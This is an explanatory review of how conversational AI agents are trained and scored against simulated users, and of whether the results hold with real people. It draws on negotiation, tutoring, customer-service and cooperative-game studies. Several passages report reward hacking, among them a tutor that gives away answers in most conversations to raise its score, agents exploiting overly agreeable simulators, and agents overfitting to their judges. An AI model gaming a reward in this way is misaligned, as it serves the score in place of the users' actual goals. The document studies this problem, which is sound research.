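# Do conversation outcomes measured with simulated partners hold for real people?

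## Simulated counterparts and how conversation outcomes are scored

A conversational agent is an AI system that pursues a task by exchanging messages with another party, called its counterpart. It may negotiate the price of a used car with a buyer, help a student solve an algebra problem, or move a customer's flight to another day. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Developers commonly grade agents by the conversation outcome, a single score based on how the conversation ended rather than on the quality of individual messages. A negotiator's score depends on the price, a tutor's on whether the student can now solve the problem, and a service agent's on whether the new booking is in the airline's records.

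Grading conversations by outcome is appealing largely because nobody has to define a good message. The method needs many conversations, though, and the agent's partner in them is usually a simulator, a program that plays the buyer, student or customer. Developers use simulators to compare agents and to train them. An agent's score with a simulator is a prediction of how it will do once deployed with real people, and the prediction can be wrong.

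### One step of training

An agent's policy is its way of choosing what to say, given the conversation so far. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities over possible messages, so the model can answer the same complaint with an apology in one run and a question in the next. The model's numerical weights determine these probabilities, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights through trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a higher reward.

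Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor this way. The tutor was a language model with seven billion weights, and a second language model, which did not change during training, played the student. For each problem, the two models held eight separate conversations of at most sixteen turns, which differed because both models chose their words partly at random. After each conversation, the student model attempted the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts was the main part of the reward. Another language model checked the transcript for signs that the tutor gave the answer away or was unhelpful, and the program deducted a penalty if any of its verdicts was negative.

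Next the program compares each conversation with the rest of its group. Suppose six of the eight earn a reward of 0.5 and two earn 0.9. The average is 0.6, so the two good conversations are 0.3 above it and the other six are 0.1 below. The program scales these differences by the spread of the group, then changes the tutor's weights so that its messages in the two good conversations become slightly more probable and its messages in the other six slightly less. This technique is called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It leaves the student's words out of the adjustment and, in this study, treats all of the tutor's messages in a conversation alike. A clumsy opening question in a successful conversation therefore gets as much credit as the hint that helped the student, and training distinguishes the two only over many conversations. The adjusted tutor then moves on to new problems.

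Researchers model a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions taken one after another. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the agent's next message, and the transition to the next state is the counterpart's reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, accordingly count simulated users among "text world models", functions that take a situation and a candidate action and predict in words what follows. The simulator is thus a large part of the environment in which the agent's policy improves, and changing the simulator changes the problem the policy learns to solve.

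### Why developers replace people

Researchers use simulated partners mainly because they cost less than people. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people to hold 909 conversations with nine AI assistants about mathematics problems and document writing. The conversations took more than 20 minutes each and cost around $10,000 in total, or $11 each. Their simulated users cost less than 3% of that.

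Training increases the number of conversations needed. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers on 128 conversations per step for up to 104 steps, or 13,312 conversations in a run of that length. With human buyers, at $11 and 20 minutes per conversation, that run would cost about $146,000 and take some 4,400 hours of the buyers' time, and the study trained nine sellers. For some groups, the limit is access rather than money. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) cites a lack of access to enough students as its reason for simulating one.

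Simulators also make a test repeatable. Tabacof and Joglekar put every seller through the same 1,152 negotiations, with the same two buyers and the same private preferences, so differences in score came from the seller or from chance, not from easier customers. People vary much more. In Dou and colleagues' study, 34 pairs of paid participants happened to work on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, and in about a third of those pairs only one person reached the right answer.

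Simulated partners also spare real people from dealing with a half-trained agent that behaves badly. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its buyer learned to open with low offers, then made them so low that negotiations deadlocked for part of training. Only later did it learn to argue for its price. The sellers were programs, so no real seller lost a sale.

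### Kinds of simulator

The oldest kind is the rule-based simulator, which follows hand-written rules about what to say and what to accept. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, built one that plays a customer buying cinema tickets. For each conversation, it draws a goal from a file. The goal contains details the customer will insist on, such as the film, the date and the number of seats, and details the customer wants to find out. The program keeps a stack of things still to say, called an agenda, and removes items as the conversation proceeds. Templates turn most items into sentences. In some tests, the program garbles a detail to mimic a misunderstanding.

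Most earlier research on task-oriented dialogue trained agents against some kind of simulator, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). Writing rules for a simulator takes skill and patience; *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reports many corner cases even for a task as simple as finding a restaurant. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that researchers often misclassify the agenda-based approach as rule-based when it is a probabilistic framework. The simulated cinema customer fits the rule-based label well enough, since its rules are hand-written.

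A role-play simulator needs no rules. The developer instructs a general language model to play, say, a customer who wants to return a lamp and would rather not explain why, and lets it improvise. This is quick to set up in any setting, and Tabacof and Joglekar used it for their buyers. However, these models are trained to be helpful assistants and still sound like assistants when they play someone else. Dou and colleagues found their simulated users too wordy and too polite, and got closer to real users by adding a profile to the instructions that described what the person already understands, how long their messages run, and how they give feedback.

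A fine-tuned simulator is a language model with further training on what real people wrote in such conversations. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model to predict the person's next message from a summary of what the person wanted and the conversation so far. The model also learned when people stop replying. As the assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics tasks with a role-play user and 57.4% with the fine-tuned one. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but both figures come from simulators, so the drop alone doesn't show which is closer to what real people would get.

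Fine-tuning needs records, and any one person leaves few. The median learner in the English-writing data used for *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had written three essays. The researchers therefore trained one model on many students' records, then adapted a copy to each student. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes a possible further stage, which uses reinforcement learning to train the simulated student towards particular student-like behaviour.

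Self-play is a special case in which the counterpart is a copy of the agent. It needs no separate simulator, and the opposition gets stronger as the agent does. But it includes no information about how people behave unless the developers add some. Tabacof and Joglekar's buyers, by contrast, were frozen models with no reward of their own, so the seller faced the same opposition throughout training.

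### What counts as a good ending

In bargaining the score is usually arithmetic. Liu and colleagues reward a buyer with the share of the available gain that it captures:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

The buyer's reward is (B − P)/(B − C), where B is the buyer's private budget, C is the seller's private cost and P is the agreed price. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 gives a reward of 15/20, or 0.75. Ending without a deal gives 0, and a bid above the budget ends the conversation with a reward of −1. The seller's reward is calculated similarly. In one negotiation from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the seller's cost was $18.75, the list price was $34.99 and the item sold for $32.50, so the seller's reward was (32.50 − 18.75)/(34.99 − 18.75) = 0.847.

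Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts have seven to ten terms, and each side privately cares more about some than others. Their score runs from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with −0.3 for no deal, so a seller scores higher by signing even the worst contract than by walking away. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, by contrast, a buyer whose budget is below the seller's cost does best to leave, since any deal would give a negative reward.

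Tutoring is meant to produce learning, which shows in a later test that the student takes alone. A simulated student can't take such a test, because no time passes for it after the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues test their simulated student immediately after the conversation, while the model can still see the transcript. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* measures only whether the student answers correctly in the next turn. In both cases, the model can succeed by repeating an answer it has just read. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues switched off the penalty for poor teaching, their tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points and gave the solution away in 89.5% of conversations. With the penalty at its strongest setting, the gain was 21.2 points, and the tutor gave the solution away in 5.4% of conversations.

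Customer service conversations are usually scored as a success or a failure. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and shop customers, a program compares the company's database after the conversation with the state it should be in. In Li and colleagues' cinema simulator, a conversation succeeds if the agent answers every question and books a ticket that meets the customer's conditions. If no such ticket exists and the agent correctly says so, the conversation counts as a failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could arguably be a success, but they count it as a failure because no ticket was booked.

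### Producing the replies and judging the result

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point out that a simulator can do two separate jobs. It produces the counterpart's turns, and it may also evaluate the agent. Dou and colleagues distinguish the two jobs in their notation, with one symbol for the simulated user and another for the rater, which can be a language model or a formula. In *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the user's replies, while fixed rules decide whether the agent has completed the task. In the tutoring study, the student model did both jobs, since it held the conversation and then took the test.

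The distinction helps in tracing an error, because a simulator that talks like a customer may still rate service much higher than customers do. A strict scoring formula does not necessarily remove the simulator's influence. In a negotiation, for example, the final price is recorded, but a simulated counterpart agreed to it. Liu and colleagues recognized that their buyer could profit from concessions no rational seller would make, so their system intercepts any reply in which the seller model goes below its own cost. This check would not catch a seller model that concedes too easily while staying above cost.

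### Level, ranking and gain

Researchers say that a result transfers when it holds with real people as well as with the simulator. This can mean that the score stays about the same, so a hypothetical agent that completes 80% of requests with the simulator also completes about 80% with customers. It can also mean that several agents rank in the same order with both, or that an agent that improved by training against the simulator has also improved with people.

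| | Requests completed with the simulator | Requests completed with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 82% | 61% |
| Agent B | 74% | 52% |
| Agent C | 65% | 40% |
| Agent C after training against the simulator | 85% | 41% |

Every agent's score with the simulator differs from its score with customers by at least 21 points. The ranking of A, B and C is the same with both, so a company that only wanted to choose among the three could have trusted the simulator. After training on the simulator, agent C gains 20 points with it but only one with customers. The simulator now places C ahead of A, while with customers C is still far behind B. Nobody could have predicted this from the first three rows. Agents that were not trained on this simulator probably differ mostly in general competence, which helps with any counterpart, whereas training favours whatever raises this simulator's score.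 A simulator can also overstate every agent's score by 20 points and still yield gains that hold in full with customers.

Evidence about the level of simulated scores is often taken as evidence about how well they rank assistants, and vice versa. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates on τ-bench's shop tasks shift by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model plays the customer. This is a finding about level. Dou and colleagues' main result is closer to ranking. They measured how well ratings from simulated conversations put assistants in the same order as people's ratings, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In mathematics tutoring, their user profiles raised the figure from 0.61 to 0.77. But each of the 27 data points behind it is one of nine assistants at one of three levels of difficulty, so the figure can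 rise because the two sets of ratings agree about which problems go badly, as well as about which assistant is better.

Gains can fail to carry over even from one simulated partner to another. Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller model at an unusually high learning rate, meaning larger adjustments at each step, and its average score with two buyers not used in training rose by 0.050. Most of the improvement came with the buyer from the same model family as the training buyers.

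Measuring how much training improves an agent's results with people requires testing it with people both before and after training. Qian and colleagues found that the simulator used in training affects the result. They also had real people play two guessing games with their trained agents. Their smaller agent scored 0.61 on one game with a simulated player and 0.78 with people, who gave fuller hints than the simulator's "yes", "no" and "maybe". The untrained version had scored 0.49 with the simulated player, but they report no score for it with people, whose fuller hints might have helped it just as much.

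## Why a policy can score well with a simulator and badly with people: the theory

An agent's conversation partner is the transition function of the conversation, because the partner sets the probability of each possible next reply. A simulator and the people it stands for reply with different probabilities, so an agent moved from simulated customers to real ones has the same policy in a different environment.

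*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) uses this view to explain why role-play simulators can make poor training partners. Such a simulator replies predictably, so a given message from the assistant nearly always leads to the same next state. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Training with such a simulator therefore covers only a narrow part of the conversations the assistant will later have.

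### Errors in the replies and errors in the scoring

People may differ from a simulator both in how they reply and in how they judge the result, which Zhou and colleagues call the behavioural gap and the evaluative gap. A developer can separate the two by running the automatic scorer on conversations with real people. Suppose a service agent scores 0.80 with simulated customers, the same scorer gives it 0.65 on conversations with real customers, and 55% of those customers say the agent solved their problem. The behavioural gap is then 0.15 and the evaluative gap 0.10, for a total of 0.25.

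Even strict scoring rules can be wrong in this way. Zhou and colleagues point out that a program that compares a database with its expected final state may give a failing score to an agent that solved the problem by another valid method.

### How errors in the replies add up

The theory puts a limit on the error in the simulator's replies, measured by total variation distance, which is how far two sets of probabilities fail to overlap. Suppose that at some point in a conversation 60% of real customers would accept an offer, 30% would ask a question and 10% would leave, while the simulator's probabilities are 65%, 30% and 5%. Adding the smaller figure for each response gives an overlap of 60 + 30 + 5 = 95%, so the distance is 0.05. The limit, ε, is the largest such distance at any turn.

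Now imagine running the two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with the simulator. Because their probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, one can draw the two replies jointly so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε, without changing the probabilities of either one. As long as the transcripts match, the agent faces the same situation in both and can make the same random choice of message. The transcripts therefore still match after T turns with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. If they match, a given scorer gives both the same score. If they don't, two scores between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. On average, then:

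|score with people − score with simulator| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.05 and ten turns, the limit is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. An agent could therefore succeed 80% of the time with a simulator that is 95% right at every turn, but only 40% of the time with people.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gets the same rate of decay by tracking how much probability the two processes still share after each step. The older method adds up the errors, which at 5% per turn gives 0.5 after ten turns and 1.5 after thirty, though two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The sum is too large because it counts conversations that have already diverged as if they could diverge again. Lobel and Parr also prove that their bound can't be improved without further assumptions, using a pair of environments in which the gap is exactly as large as the bound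 allows. In a conversational version, real customers always stay to the end and the agent always helps them, while the simulated customer hangs up with probability 5% at each of ten turns. The agent then succeeds with 100% of real customers and about 60% of simulated ones.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that simulator errors compound quadratically over the turns of a dialogue. Their theorem covers rewards summed over all turns, so an early divergence can distort every later reward. But their own training procedure gives a single reward at the end, and for a single final outcome score the limit on the error grows at most in proportion to the number of turns.

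The bound also shows why a "typical" simulated user is not enough. Suppose 70% of people would give a certain reply at each turn, and the simulator always gives it. That reply is the best single guess, but ε is still 0.30, and the bound after ten turns is 0.97.

### The error has to be small where the new policy goes

The simulator's error, ε, depends on the policy being tested as well as on the simulator. A simulator can be accurate in one kind of conversation and badly wrong in another, and the bound depends on its accuracy in the conversations that the policy produces. Wang and colleagues therefore define the error over the histories that arise when the policy talks to real users.

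Developers usually check or fine-tune a simulator on past conversations conducted by an older agent or human staff. Suh and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a simulator on conversations that people had with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, between April 2023 and May 2024. Such records contain no reactions to things the older agent or staff never said.

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, using the example of a shop. An owner who sells out of the usual order learns that customers wanted everything in stock, but not whether they would have bought more. Refitting the simulator to these sales can't correct a mistake about larger orders. When demand has changed only at order sizes the shop never tries, the loss from keeping the old policy grows with the square of the number of periods.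 Their model estimates each combination of situation and action separately. A language model would instead extrapolate from similar messages, and might do so well, but checking this requires trying the new behaviour on some real people. Parikh and colleagues recommend a limited randomized experiment when mistakes would cause large losses and the environment may not have changed.

### Why training favours the simulator's mistakes

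A simulator's errors would matter less if they were random across policies, but the highest score would still be too high on average. Suppose two policies each succeed with 50% of people, and the simulator's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be ten points too high or too low. The simulator is right on average for either policy, but a developer who picks the higher score will see 60% in three cases out of four and 40% in the other, an average of 55%. With ten such policies, the highest score is almost always 60%.

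*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) proves a general version of this for robots trained in physics simulators. The best score found in simulation overstates the best achievable score, even when the simulator's errors average out to zero. The paper calls this simulation optimization bias. Operations researchers call it the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

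Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it reinforces whatever earned the reward, including messages that work only because of a quirk in the simulator, rather than choosing from a fixed list. Muratore and colleagues warn that a robot will learn to use a flaw in the simulated physics if doing so raises its reward, and may then damage itself in reality. In conversation, the likely flaw is a simulated partner that agrees too easily. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A person would reject it and ask for a revision, but an uncalibrated simulator might accept it with a compliment, teaching the agent that flawed edits earn reward. *DIAL* (2025), a study of simulated users for dialogue systems, suggests that less realistic simulators also inflate success rates in testing by complying too readily, but leaves this as a hypothesis because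 checking it would take real users.

This can reverse a ranking. For example, a seller's cost is 60 and the buyer can pay up to 100. The seller can split the difference and ask 80, or insist on 100. Nearly all simulated buyers accept any price within their budget, while most real people refuse a deal that leaves them no gain. Insisting on 100 can therefore earn more than asking 80 with simulated buyers but less with real people.

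| | Ask 80 | Insist on 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's gain from a sale | 20 | 40 |
| Simulated buyers who accept | 95% | 90% |
| Average gain with simulated buyers | 19 | 36 |
| Real buyers who accept | 90% | 30% |
| Average gain with real buyers | 18 | 12 |

With simulated buyers, insisting earns the seller nearly twice as much as splitting, but with people it earns a third less. Suppose the seller starts out always splitting, by asking 80. A pilot with real buyers would find an average gain of 18, against 19 in simulation, and the developer would reasonably trust the simulator. Training then makes the seller insist more and more often, so the training curve rises while results with people fall. When the seller insists in half of its negotiations, its average gain is 27.5 in simulation and 15 with people. When it always insists, the figures are 36 and 12.

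The pilot correctly measured the simulator's error at a price of 80, which is only 0.05, but the error at a price of 100 is 0.60. If the error had been 0.05 at both prices, at least 85% of people would have paid 100, insisting would have earned at least 34, and the ranking would have held.

An imperfect scoring rule can mislead training in the same way even if every simulated reply is realistic. The mathematics tutor, for example, gave away solutions to raise its student's success rate. Suh and colleagues rewarded their assistants with the average of two language models' ratings. An assistant can overfit to its judges' biases, so they used three other models as judges in one of their main tests. This can expose a bias that only the training judges have, but not one that all the models share.

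### What the bound leaves open

Theory limits how wrong a simulated score can be, but the limit is usually too loose to settle a practical question. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimized in the wrong environment falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the maximum error in the simulated score. With a simulator error of ε = 0.05 per turn over ten turns, that allows a loss of up to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

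ε is hard to define for free text. Two real customers would rarely write exactly the same words (one might write "Thanks, that works" and the other "ok great"), so a distance calculated over exact wording is close to 1 for any pair of speakers. A developer can instead compare replies by type, such as accepting, refusing or asking, but the bound then applies only if the agent would have continued in much the same way after different wordings of the same type of reply.

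Many errors in the replies also don't change the outcome, or change it about equally for every policy. In the seller example, insisting on 100 beats splitting the difference as long as more than 45% of people accept. If 50% did, the simulator's 90% would be badly wrong, but it would still rank the two policies correctly. A small ε guarantees that simulated scores are close to real ones, but a large ε doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. Only a test with people can show that, and one of the cleanest tests doesn't involve language.

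### Cooks who had only practised with themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. Because the goal of the game is to earn points, there is no scoring error, and any gap between scores with simulated partners and scores with people comes from the partner's behaviour.

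Some agents trained by self-play. Others trained in a population of agents that played each other, with copies of the best replacing the worst. A third group trained with a program that imitates people. To build it, the researchers recorded about sixteen games between humans in each of five kitchens and fitted the program to half of the games. They fitted a separate imitation program to the other half and used it in place of a human partner in the tests.

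The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves. With the human stand-in, they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agents trained with a human model did much better. The researchers then paired agents with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best of the others in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play, p < 0.01 against the population method) but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do.

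The agents failed with people because they had learned conventions that self-play never penalized. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it stood waiting for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other one. In another, each agent acted as if traffic always went round the counter in one direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues argue that such mistakes do more harm in cooperation than in competition. When one player's loss is the other's gain, an opponent who plays worse than expected leaves the agent better off, which helps explain how programs trained by self-play could beat human experts at Go. In cooperation, a partner who does something unexpected leaves both worse off. Tutoring and customer service are cooperative. Bargaining is partly cooperative because both sides lose when a deal fails, which is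 why the stubborn seller loses money.

The human model in this experiment was crude. It sometimes walked into an obstacle repeatedly, so the researchers made it move at random when stuck. It predicted people very poorly in two of the five kitchens. Even so, the human-trained agent ranked above the others both in tests with a stand-in built the same way and in tests with people. The crudeness caused more problems when an agent relied heavily on the model's details. An agent that planned its moves against one imitation of people got stuck in loops when its partner was the other imitation, although both came from the same kind of data.

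### Practice with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the human model helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations, and not because it resembled people. They thought this unlikely, since the population method should also have added variety but had not helped.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more strongly in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could settle on its own conventions, and saved a version of each at the start of training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 versions. When 114 people played with the different agents, the new agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and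 participants preferred it as a partner.

Most of the benefit came from the partly trained partners. Without them, the agent's average with a stand-in for a human player fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7. Strouse and colleagues observed that people often stand still, which fully trained partners rarely do, so an agent that has practised only with experts has never had to deal with it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to work with people without any data from them. It doesn't show that varied partners beat a good model of people, because the human model used for comparison was weak, based on half the data from only five games per kitchen. The researchers chose which agents to test with people by first pairing them with unfamiliar programs, and the same method did best in both tests.

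Later studies that varied the partners in other ways found similar improvements. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* tested four agents with 25 people. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score of people paired with an expert human, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a method that exposes agents to varied, imperfect partners did better than its rivals with 40 people. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between programs, so the ranking of the methods carried over to people better than the scores themselves.

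Varied training partners help only if the variety includes what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with both onions and tomatoes, in which a person who dislikes onions tries to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method ignores this preference, adds onions and produces a worthless mixture. All its training partners, good and bad, had pursued the same points, so none preferred tomatoes. Muratore and colleagues' method of training robots on many simulators with different physical settings has the same limit, because their guarantee covers only a real system that resembles one drawn from the same range of settings.

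Another option is to train one agent on arbitrary kitchen layouts. Carroll and colleagues suggested this on the theory that the agent would need general habits of cooperation that people also use. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 and that self-play alone then produced agents that worked well with people. Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners. In two kitchens their agent had never seen, it scored higher with 73 people than both Jha and colleagues' agent and agents trained in those kitchens. In a simpler game where two players must meet at the same spot, Jha and colleagues' agents still formed private conventions despite the varied surroundings, and they got only about half the combined method's score when both the partner and the locations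 were new.

All of these agents choose among six actions in a small kitchen. Strouse and colleagues caution that more complex games may require an unrealistically large population of partners to cover enough strategies. Conversation has far more possible moves, and people have goals that a simulator's developer may not have thought to include.

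## The same customer-service agent with simulated and real customers

The Overcooked experiment kept the same kitchen, agent and score and changed only the partner. Researchers have since made the same comparison in customer service, using *τ-bench* (2024), which has 115 online-shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

In every task, the agent can search a database and change records with a fixed set of tools, and it has to follow the company's written policy. The customer has a brief that the agent never sees. In one shop task, the customer has received a keyboard and a smart thermostat. They want to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, they would rather exchange only the thermostat.

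The program that checks the database afterwards accepts only one final state for each task. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer was meant to learn, such as the size of a refund. The agent earns a reward of 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. An agent that orders a silent keyboard because the customer forgot to mention which switches they wanted therefore scores 0.

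Normally a language model reads the brief and plays the customer. In the paired experiments, a person reads the same brief and types the customer's messages to the same agent.

### 451 people and 31 models in the same role

Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 tasks this way. They recruited 451 people living in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each covered every task, for 495 conversations in total. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

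The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and the highest rate was 77.8%. A company that relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, when the number with real customers would be about 36.

The models were easier customers than people. They wrote polished, polite messages, whereas people were often curt. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had fewer than three words, compared with 29.0% of people's. A polite word such as "please" or "thanks" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. The models also gave more information at once. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't identify the order. GPT-4o gave the same details in full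 sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, and the person took eight.

Models and people also differed in how they expressed doubt and reacted to mistakes. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, and in one conversation wrote that it was crossing its fingers over an email address. When the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, one person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, whereas GPT-4o, in the same task, apologized and asked the agent to help find the right one. GPT-4o switched to a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. People were more accusatory than any of the models.

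Two smaller-scale comparisons also found differences between simulated users and people. Seshadri and colleagues found polite wording in 39.2% of simulated customers' messages and 19.9% of people's, although the conversations were about equally long. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found distinct and consistent differences.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simulators put the agent in "easy mode". This is plausible, since an agent that gets every detail at the start has fewer chances to go wrong. However, they measured the customers' behaviour and the agent's success separately, so the study doesn't show which of the simulated customers' habits raised the success rate, or by how much. Testing that would require a simulator in which one habit changes at a time.

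### Measuring how closely a simulator resembles people

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover the four kinds of behaviour: communication style, information given, clarification and reaction to errors. Each is the average score across several measures, such as the share of very short messages. To score a measure, the researchers take the values for simulated and real customers, divide twice the smaller value by the sum of the two, and multiply by 100. For example, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were very short, compared with 29.0% of people's, so the score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 = 6.7. Identical values would score 100.

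ECE stands for expected calibration error. It measures how far the agent's success with the simulator is from its success with people, after sorting the tasks by difficulty:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |success with people at level i − success with the simulator at level i|

The weight wᵢ is the share of conversations at that level of difficulty. A made-up example shows why the sorting matters:

| Tasks | Share of conversations | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap |
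|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 25% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Easy | 25% | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

The calibration error is 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 15 points. The overall success rates differ by only five points (60% with the simulator and 55% with people) because the simulator underestimates success on the hard tasks and overestimates it on the others, and these errors partly cancel.

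Eval compares participants' ratings of the agent with a language model's. After each conversation, participants answered survey questions, such as how efficient the agent was, how human it seemed, and whether they would use it again. The language model answered the same questions, and Eval falls as its answers differ more from the participants'.

DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model, had the highest index of the 31, at 76.0. Its reactions to errors were close to people's (87.6), but its style was not (45.1). The three groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with one another (92.7 in an appendix table that uses different calibration figures). More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9.

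The index mainly measures fidelity, and a simulator can score well on it and still mispredict the outcome. GPT-5.1 ranked fifth, but its calibration error of 0.331 was one of the largest in the study. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, had a lower index (68.2) and an unrealistic style (38.5), but a calibration error of only 0.099. Two groups of people differed by 0.069, so this simulator predicted success nearly as well as a second group of people. The calibration figures are unreliable, though, because some change a lot in the appendix table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error drops from 0.216 to 0.081, the same as the human figure in that table, and GPT-5.1's falls to 0.172. Qwen3-Next-80B stays close to people in both tables.

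The behaviour scores also compare averages. If half of customers are polite in every message and the other half in none, a simulator that is polite in every second message has the same average politeness but behaves like neither group.

### Fine-tuned simulators and the wrong kind of difficulty

Four of the 31 simulators were fine-tuned to imitate people or to play characters, and the agent did worse with each of them than with real people. This may look like progress, since the usual complaint is that simulators are too easy. Naous and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o completed fewer tasks with a fine-tuned simulated user than with a role-play one, and they took this as a sign of realism.

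Zhou and colleagues instead think the agent failed because the specialized models playing the customer were poor at following instructions and lost track of the request. A customer on τ-bench has to remember a detailed brief over many turns, including conditions such as exchanging only the thermostat if the right keyboard is out of stock. One of the models, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It also averaged 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message, against 2.6 for people, and almost never sounded unsure. The four models' index scores, between 46.5 and 66.9, support this explanation, although the researchers don't report checking the failed conversations for the cause.

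A lower success rate therefore doesn't make a simulator more realistic. Even an exact match could be accidental. A simulator that is too helpful in most conversations but departs from its instructions in others could produce a success rate of 63.6% because the two errors offset each other, not because it behaves like real customers. For the same reason, researchers who train a simulator until tasks are as hard with it as with people still need to check why the tasks are hard.

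### The automatic reward and the customer's verdict

So far, success has meant passing the program's check. Zhou and colleagues also asked each participant whether the agent had completed the task, and the answers had little relation to the check's results. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check and 67% of those that passed. They rated the other 33% of the passing conversations as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

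At a pass rate of 63.6%, about 315 of the 495 conversations passed and 180 failed. Participants called about 127 of the failures successful and about 104 of the passes less than successful, so the program's result differed from the customer's rating in nearly half of all conversations. The overall success rates were still close, at 64% according to the program and roughly 68% according to participants. A company that measured only the overall rate might never notice the problem, but it would be a problem for reinforcement learning, which depends on the score of each conversation.

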